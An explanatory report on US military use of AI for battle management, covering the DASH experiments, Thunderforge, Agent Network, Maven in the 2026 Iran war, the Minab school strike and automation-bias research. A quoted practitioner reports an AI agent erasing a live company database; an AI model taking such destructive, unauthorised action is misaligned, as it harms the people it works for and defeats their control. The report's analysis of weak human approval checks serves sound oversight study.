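The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each gave teams of programmers up to two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for one of the 13 battle management decisions. Battle managers, the people who normally make these decisions, then worked through simulated combat.

| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
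|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about an object | Which weapon to use | How to carry out the action |
| Programming teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| People without AI | Baseline for comparison | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid |
| With AI | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid answers | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans valid |

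In DASH-1, US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. The software made errors about as often as people did, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Some of the sevenfold increase in speed could have come from practice, because everyone worked without the software first, but practice alone is unlikely to make experienced people that much faster.

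DASH-2 produced the two best-known figures, 16 minutes and 8 seconds. Major General Robert Claude described the results as courses of action, and headlines called them battle plans. But the task was "match effectors", which is closer to the weapon-target assignment problem than to planning a whole strike. Battle managers received a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The options included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, some of which the Air Force personnel had little training to use.

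The size of the speed-up depends on the measure. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold increase in speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and got about 400-fold. Ohlund gave a figure of 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and one participant told the same reporter that the task took about 10 minutes without AI. Some of these figures may include the time people spent using the recommendations, which would explain much of the difference.

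Officials also seemed to disagree about accuracy. Henley's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Days later, Claude said that its options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that proposes an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather.

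Both descriptions can be right. If 30% of options are invalid whether people or software produce them, three human options will include about one invalid option and 10 software options will include three, so somebody has to catch more errors even at the same rate. Matching people under pressure may not be a high standard either, since more than half of the human plans in DASH-3 were invalid. The software's errors may also be easy to fix. For one company, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left too little time to build in checks.

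DASH-3 came closest to real planning. Personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour to solve problems that included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft from a damaged base, and investigating a strange radio signal. Ohlund said the software accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes and produced plans in under a minute. He also said it was up to 90% faster than people, but that would put its planning time at almost two minutes, so the exact time saved is unclear.

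### What the 97% figure covers

The Air Force compared the best of several tools with a typical human result. If six tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time in the long run, the luckiest would typically score about 93% in a test of 30 plans from each. The result is still useful, because the Air Force would want to buy the best tool. But it would need to test that tool again on new problems to find out how much of its lead was luck.

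The winning company's programmers had also prepared the data by standardising the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form their software could use, Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. If such preparation takes 10 hours and the tool then saves 18 minutes per plan, it recovers that time after about 33 plans. That could be worthwhile in a long campaign, but not if the packet changes completely every morning. Newer language models could probably do much of this preparation, though someone would still have to check that they had translated the rules correctly.

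The people worked under harder conditions than usual. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems involved every domain. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, because getting approval for new software on secret networks can take months. They also deliberately put the participants under time pressure. Ohlund said that people, unlike the computer, forgot or misremembered parts of the packet.

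Experienced specialists working with familiar systems would probably have done better than 48%. But under JADC2, commanders and staff are expected to use weapons from other services, so they will have to handle unfamiliar problems. The experiment is good evidence that software can help an overloaded crew remember its options, but much weaker evidence that software plans better than a full staff with specialists from each service.

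A valid plan can still be incomplete. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. They did not catch the software hallucinating, or inventing facts, but Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action was only one of the 13 battle management decisions.

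### Linking the decisions in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions from the earlier experiments in a larger event called MASH. One company's tool recommended what to do about a target, another's chose the weapons, and a third's built the course of action. A program called an orchestrator passed data between the tools. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers.

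An Air Force captain quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said that one task took the captain's team 50 minutes to an hour without the software, and that with it they could complete five or six in the same time. This gain is much smaller than the 120-fold speed-up from DASH-2, but it is probably a better guide to what a crew would experience, because it seems to cover the whole task and not only the calculation. However, it is one captain's estimate, and the team had gained a week of practice between the two attempts.

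Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, that falls to 34%. A later tool might catch an earlier tool's mistake, or it might build a detailed plan on that mistake. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way but that initial trends resembled the earlier successes.

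The next DASH took place in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. The tools had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The scenarios now included rules of engagement that changed during the battle. In the same article, Henley reported that the teams showed they could significantly speed up the kill chain, but gave no times or error rates.

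Ohlund said that the July experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. This matters because the plan that looks best on paper may be the one the enemy expects. For example, a northern attack might succeed 90% of the time if the enemy guards the south, but only 20% if it guards the north. A southern attack might succeed 60% of the time if the enemy guards the north and 30% if it guards the south. An attacker who always goes north succeeds only 20% of the time once the enemy notices the pattern. An attacker who chooses at random, going north 30% of the time and south 70%, succeeds 48% of the time whichever side the enemy guards. A tool that always recommends the top-ranked plan could lose this advantage, particularly if the enemy has similar software.

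### The burden of checking

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for about 20 problems. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one tool's output.

Looking only at the top three solutions for each problem cuts the work to 60 solutions, or one hour. This depends on a good ranking. If 30% of solutions are invalid and the errors are independent, all three will be invalid for fewer than 3% of problems. But solutions from the same software often share a mistake. If a tool ignores cloud cover, it may recommend an infrared weapon in all three solutions.

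Software can reject many bad plans automatically. For example, it can calculate whether a jet has enough fuel far more reliably than a tired officer can. But it cannot detect that an airfield has closed if nobody has entered the closure in its data, and neither can a second program using the same data.

Checking a random sample of the plans does not solve the problem either. If a reviewer checks 100 of 6,000 plans and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all the plans are wrong. That could still leave as many as about 180 bad plans, and the commander might choose one of them. Sampling is useful for deciding whether to trust a tool in general, but somebody also has to check the plan that forces will carry out.

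Software can save a lot of time even with careful checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches every invalid plan, and the planner starts again whenever a plan fails. With the DASH-3 figures, people would need (19 + 5)/0.48 = 50 minutes on average to get a valid plan. A tool that takes one minute and is right 97% of the time would need (1 + 5)/0.97, or about six minutes. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would still need less than nine. But checking would take up most of the time with the tool, so any pressure to go faster would be pressure to shorten the checks.

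It may also be hard to find people who can check the plans. Some DASH-3 participants lacked experience with the systems in their plans, so they might also miss a subtle error in a plan from the software, and automation bias could make this more likely. Specialists could each check the part they understand, with a space officer reviewing the satellites and a naval officer the ships. That would be safer, but waiting for them could use up much of the time the software saved.

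### Campaign plans and networks of agents

The DASH problems lasted an hour or less, whereas a campaign plan may cover months and an entire region. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, chose Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype for this larger task. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale AI's agents (programs that carry out tasks over several steps), Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. Its first users are the commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), its uses include developing campaigns, dividing resources across a region and testing plans in simulated wars.

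Simulation could be especially useful for planning because a staff rarely has time to play out more than a few versions of a campaign. Scale AI has described a system that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. If a plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, the staff can study the other 100 and might find that most of the failures began with the loss of the same port. But the 90% success rate depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the designers have assumed that an ally will open its airfields, the runs will not test whether the plan works without them.

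The main published result for Thunderforge is that planners worked 36% faster. Scale AI's sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about Scale AI's work, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

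Before developing courses of action, the staff carries out mission analysis, working out what higher headquarters wants, what forces are available and what limits apply. If this takes 10 hours of a 40-hour planning process and the tool cuts it by 36%, the staff saves 3.6 hours, or 9% of the total. The 36% figure is better evidence than a participant's impression because the tests used control groups, but the summary does not name the organisation that ran the tests.

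AI might save more labour than time. An experiment with officer students, described in Small Wars Journal, compared a staff of 14 using standard methods for mission analysis with a team of two who built AI agents to do it. According to the write-up, the findings offer a blueprint for faster mission analysis, but people who can build their own agents are probably not typical staff officers.

The Pentagon expanded its use of such tools before more complete results were available. In May 2026 it awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract to help sort data and support decisions, five times the size of a deal from September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

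The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 included a still broader project, Agent Network. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, described the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" and required a first demonstration within six months. It announced the launch in June, with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners and Palantir and the start-up Lumbra as the main contractors.

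Thunderforge helps staff during planning sessions, whereas Agent Network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. For example, one agent might detect that a launcher has left its garage, and others might check which forces are nearby and draft two ways to attack it. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. But the agents still influence the choice, because if they find 40 possible targets and show the commander only three, the commander may never learn about the others.

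Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, has argued that AI agents built on language models face a mathematical limit. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, the small piece of text that it reads or writes. Sikka concluded that a model will make things up when a task needs more calculation than its tokens allow, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). His argument is a good reason not to use a language model alone to solve a huge scheduling problem. It is a weaker objection to a network of agents, because an agent can pass the problem to an optimiser and report the answer.

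A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, said he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent had erased a live database, and warned of a confident agent with no "logbook, or a human who owns the call".

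## The Maven Smart System in exercises and war

The Pentagon is still testing planning tools and agents, but US forces have already used the Maven Smart System in a war. It helped them choose and strike targets from the first day of the attack on Iran in February 2026, and its use there is the best test so far of command software outside an experiment. Most published figures count the targets Maven helped a staff handle, but very few show how often the staff had identified those targets correctly.

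### What an operator sees and does

An operator works from a map that combines reports from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Drawing on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, CSIS describes a strike that runs as follows:

1. Computer-vision software finds a possible target in drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. The operator checks the label and selects the target.
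3. An algorithm proposes and ranks forces that could attack it, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The operator chooses one and orders the strike.
5. The operator watches the target through the sensors to assess the result.

The operator can choose an option lower on the list. If the map shows friendly soldiers close to the target, it may be better to wait for a slower jet with a more accurate bomb.

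Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Both have reasons to praise Maven, which Stanley's office runs and Cukor helped create, but their accounts match the "swivel chair" routine that GAO's auditors described.

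Some of what outsiders know about Maven comes from Palantir, including unpublished documents that CSIS reviewed. The claim that all users share a live, synchronised view of the battlefield comes from these documents. Palantir also says that the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and projected about 80,000 a year later, but nobody has published a count for that date.

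### What language models add

Computer vision labels objects in pictures, while a language model can work with reports and answer questions in plain English. Anthropic's model Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents in Maven, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role, in which adding Claude let commanders list targets of one kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

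A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. For example, a model might find that the same three trucks leave a depot the night before every missile launch, which no single picture would show.

Palantir describes three tools for such work in its documents. Maven Threads analyses uploaded documents, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on a command's own data, and Maven Logic lets people build new functions without writing code. Another feature helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process that often keeps data off shared networks. In Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant for courses of action, but the features shown were ones the company was still planning.

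An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models made it five times faster again. If the two gains multiply, work that once took a day would take about half an hour. CSIS repeats the figures without saying how they were measured.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed Maven for artillery through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software throughout, in 90-day cycles.

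*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If both figures count the same kind of work, Maven let one person do the work of about 100.

The study does not define "performance", however, or say who made the comparison. Performance could mean targets handled per hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the right target, and a team could match the 2003 cell on one of these while doing worse on another. The study was based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven, and on observation of one development exercise. It was meant to explain how the military had managed to build the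 system, and it deliberately left out details of how the system works.

The two headcounts may also cover different groups, since the 20 were members of the targeting cell itself, whereas the 2,000 may include people who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The 2003 cell was also hunting a real enemy, and it lacked the next two decades of improvements in satellites and networks. Even so, if a fair count were 200 people against 2,000, Maven would still free 1,800 for other work.

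Probasco also reported that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. On another occasion, soldiers saw that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse and worked with developers to improve it. Maven's accuracy in identifying objects fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. The soldiers at Scarlet Dragon were exercising judgement, but they had engineers at hand and no real enemy forcing them to hurry.

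Army leaders hoped to go much further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If twenty people divided those decisions equally, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. The study reports no exercise that reached this goal.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS called this a tenfold increase over what had been possible before Maven, but gave neither a source for the comparison nor the earlier figure. Central Command ran the campaign. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said more generally in a video briefing on 11 March, quoted by Klare, that AI tools helped staff to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds".

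A tenfold increase implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. That limit would depend on the number of aircraft and missiles as well as on software, because a force with more of them can strike more targets with the same staff. A fair test would compare two campaigns with similar forces and target lists, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Much of the first day's work had also been under way for years. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and in early 2026 AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti. Maven may have ranked many of the first 1,000 targets and matched them to weapons without finding them itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the stronger claim that Claude "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true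 if Claude's suggestions came largely from the existing list.

The pace then fell. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's total. The drop more likely happened because the forces had used up the targets they had prepared, or were limited by the supply of aircraft and weapons, than because the software slowed down.

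The total is weak evidence of whether the campaign worked. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that the United States had achieved none of President Trump's stated goals. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) counted the war as another failure of strategic air power, even with AI's help.

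Maven's defenders can fairly reply that targeting software does not choose a war's aims. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. A military can destroy every target on its list and still lose the war if that does not make the enemy give in.

The war also exposed a gap in commanders' information about munitions. In September, Stanley said the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. A commander who can order 1,000 strikes in a day needs to know how many days the stock will last at that rate.

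### The strike on the school in Minab

Late in the morning of the first day, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils. By June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

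The school stood beside the base, on a site that had once been part of it. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found from satellite images that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a visible play area by 2017. US targeting data still showed a military site.

One explanation is that people failed to keep the records up to date. Albergotti's sources said in March that analysts had missed the changes in the images, along with public information that a web search would have found. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Officials also told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology.

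The databases were also poorly connected. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. JADC2 is supposed to prevent this kind of failure, so the case can serve as an argument for more integration.

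The Decoder reports that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The entrances and the play area were already there by then, so the age of the images does not fully explain the strike. Anyone who compared them with earlier images could have seen that the site had changed.

In July, CNN reported a more serious failure. Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, doing so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts to recheck the intelligence were built into the platform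 that staff used to develop targets.

If CNN's account is right, time pressure is a poor excuse, because a school, unlike a mobile launcher, cannot move during a two-minute check. Surprise may be a reason to hit many fixed sites on the first day of a war, but Washington chose that day, and staff could have checked the sites beforehand. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

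In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on an Iranian school on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, because the officials named it as one of four causes. Staff cuts shrank the Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian harm from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026).

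These accounts are mostly compatible. An outdated record might have entered a long list, software might have moved it quickly toward a strike, and too few people might have checked it before commanders waived the last warning. The dispute is over what the AI contributed. A staff working by hand from the same database might well have struck the same building, but it would have handled fewer targets that day and might have examined each more closely. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. This suggests that the software did more than pass along an old mistake, though no public evidence shows that it picked the school independently.

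Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The US government also said in a court case that it had used xAI's model Grok to support strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, 2026).

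The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing what it knows. A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but the command shared them with only a handful of officers, Cohen reported. As of early July, commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, while other sources called the omission unprecedented. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, more than seven months after the strike, the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the 3 November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

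### Whether speed costs rigour

CSIS concluded that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It based this conclusion on the software's features, such as the ability to check the AI's labels on the same screen, and did not compare error rates with and without Maven.

Cukor's recollection shows how speed and rigour could both improve, as claimed. If an analyst spent an hour on each target, the 3% spent on analysis would be less than two minutes. If software cut data collection from 58 minutes to two, the analyst could handle ten targets in an hour and spend four minutes analysing each, more than twice as long as before.

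The software does not require a staff to use the time this way. The analyst could keep to two minutes of analysis and handle 15 targets, or skip the analysis and handle 30. A commander who is judged on the number of targets will be tempted to do that. While the XVIII Airborne Corps was developing Maven, its commander, General Michael Kurilla, measured progress by the efficiency of targeting. If the reports about Minab are accurate, commanders chose volume at the start of the war even when the system warned them to check. Maven makes the use of time that CSIS describes possible, but the evidence from Iran suggests that a staff under pressure may not choose it.

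The number of strikes does not show which choice commanders usually made. The school presumably counted as one of the first day's targets, just as a missile battery would. If staff had correctly identified 99% of the 13,000 targets, they would still have been wrong about 130. A force that handles ten times as many targets would have to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of errors the same. Lawfare makes a related point, that AI spreads the effects of bad data at "unprecedented speed and scale".

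To measure accuracy, investigators would need to take a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and find out what was at each location. They would also need to count civilians killed near targets that staff had identified correctly, because a strike on a real launcher can also destroy nearby homes. The Pentagon has not published such a study. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon's shrunken civilian-harm centre has scrapped a database of records and is building an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

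### How Maven became the centre of JADC2

On 9 March, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memorandum that made Maven a programme of record. He gave the Pentagon until the end of September to complete the change. He also moved oversight of the platform from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office, and asked for a study of whether Maven should eventually be placed under a single office for CJADC2.

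The new status means the services should start organising training and maintenance. Probasco told DefenseScoop that this was useful but not strictly necessary. She thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had very little structure, and worried that a formal programme might stifle the innovation that made it popular.

Published figures for the fiscal 2027 budget request look inconsistent, but they cover overlapping things and should not be added together.

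| Amount requested | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $2.3 billion | Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management platform, as reported by CSIS |
| More than $2 billion | Mission Command Applications, the budget programme that contains Maven, as reported by DefenseScoop |
| More than $1.5 billion | Wider access to Maven, as part of Mission Command Applications |
| $60 million | A browser-based command centre for units with poor connections, also part of Mission Command Applications |

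The Joint Fires Network probably accounts for most of the difference between the two largest figures. After paying for access to Maven and the browser-based centre, Mission Command Applications has more than $400 million left, presumably for things like engineering, cloud computing and other companies' applications.

The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on Mission Command Applications in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. Its 2027 request is more than eight times the 2026 figure. DefenseScoop reported that it expects to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Palantir's main Maven contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, which is less than the Pentagon wants to spend on access to Maven in 2027 alone, so the Pentagon would have to raise the ceiling again or sign a new contract.

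By August, the Pentagon had appointed Army Colonel Molly Solsbury to direct the programme. She had served in special operations and commanded an intelligence brigade. Sources told DefenseScoop that the appointment was meant to establish Maven in command and control across the military. But they cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little evidence that Maven was moving beyond fragmented deployments. An official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", so its plans for the office may not have been final.

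In September, Stanley gave a more positive account, saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One. Replacing several systems with one is progress toward JADC2, because staff no longer have to move data between them. But the consolidation does not show that an admiral in the Pacific can use Maven to direct an Army battery, which would also require agreement on who may give the order.

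A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it was unclear whether the Pentagon wanted a platform for understanding a situation or one for commanding forces. If Maven shows where a launcher is and the commander gives the order through another system, a fault in Maven leaves the commander with worse information. If the order also goes through Maven, the same fault could stop the attack or send it to the wrong place.

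### Dependence on suppliers

The same official warned that making Maven the "platform of platforms" would tie the Pentagon to Palantir for a decade. A dispute over Maven's language model has already shown that such dependence can cause problems.

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the military's classified networks, and for some time Maven's language features relied on Claude alone. When the Pentagon renegotiated a contract with Anthropic in early 2026, it demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

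Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not simply switch on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. He said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be so again. CSIS reported that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks. Palantir says its software can work with any of them.

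Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic. A command can change its language model and keep its maps, data connections and procedures, although it should test the new model before relying on it. If it left Maven, it would have to reconnect well over a hundred data sources and retrain its staff, possibly in the middle of a war. Leaving becomes harder with every function that moves onto the platform.

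The Pentagon plans to pay other companies to build applications for Maven, which would give commanders more choice. But they would run on Palantir's platform, which could make it harder for the Pentagon to leave. Stanley told the September conference that he would rather pay for a licence than own software, because the supplier then handles development. That can bring improvements faster and more cheaply, but it gives Palantir a strong negotiating position when the licence comes up for renewal.

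## Human approval when time is short

Once the Maven Smart System has found a target, ranked the weapons and prepared the order, the operator's main remaining job is to approve or refuse the strike. The Pentagon treats this approval as evidence that people stay in control. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). How much approval achieves depends on what the operator can find out and change in the time available.

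### What a useful check requires

A person may know things missing from the data. An officer who has just heard by radio that an ambulance crew is sheltering beside a launcher can stop a strike that looks correct on screen. The officer can also judge whether destroying the launcher is worth the danger to families in the flats next door. If the officer has no chance to do either, approval still takes time but prevents almost no mistakes.

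At the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, one commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, enough to read about 14 words. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 if two people had to agree on every target. If checking a target properly takes five minutes, those 20 people could make only 240 decisions an hour, and 1,000 would require 84 people working without a break.

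The reviewer also needs independent information. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, 10 because software mislabelled a picture and 20 because a record is out of date. A reviewer who sees the same pictures and records might catch the first 10, but could not catch the other 20, however long they looked. Catching those would take a recent satellite image, a call to someone nearby or, as with the school in Minab, a web search.

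A competent officer knows what a launcher looks like and where this particular software tends to fail. Those weaknesses are hard to learn if the software keeps changing. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War called for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. An officer who has learned that one model confuses launchers with fuel tankers may have a different model a month later. The new model will probably make fewer mistakes, but the officer won't yet know what kinds to expect.

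The reviewer must be free to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing requires an explanation to a colonel, a tired officer with 72 seconds will usually approve. A commander could measure the problem by adding deliberately wrong targets to the queue, as airport security software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch only six of 20 wrong targets, the approval step is a much weaker safeguard than it appears. The system would have to block these planted targets from ever reaching a weapon.

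### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most research on automation bias comes from civilian fields such as medicine and aviation.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias with a military task and about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did 10 more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received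 no advice. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and it was wrong about half the time.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that very short training courses could make officers overconfident. But the sample contained few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

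In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public group.

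Those percentages seem to count every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the paper's statistical model gives about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. These figures are a better guide to the effect of software mistakes. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

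The cadets were already better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not show that training caused it, because West Point may admit more careful people. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar.

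Two features of the experiment probably made participants more careful than a Maven operator would be. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven draws its yellow box first. The advice was also often wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. So an operator who has seen 200 correct boxes in a row will probably look less closely at the next one.

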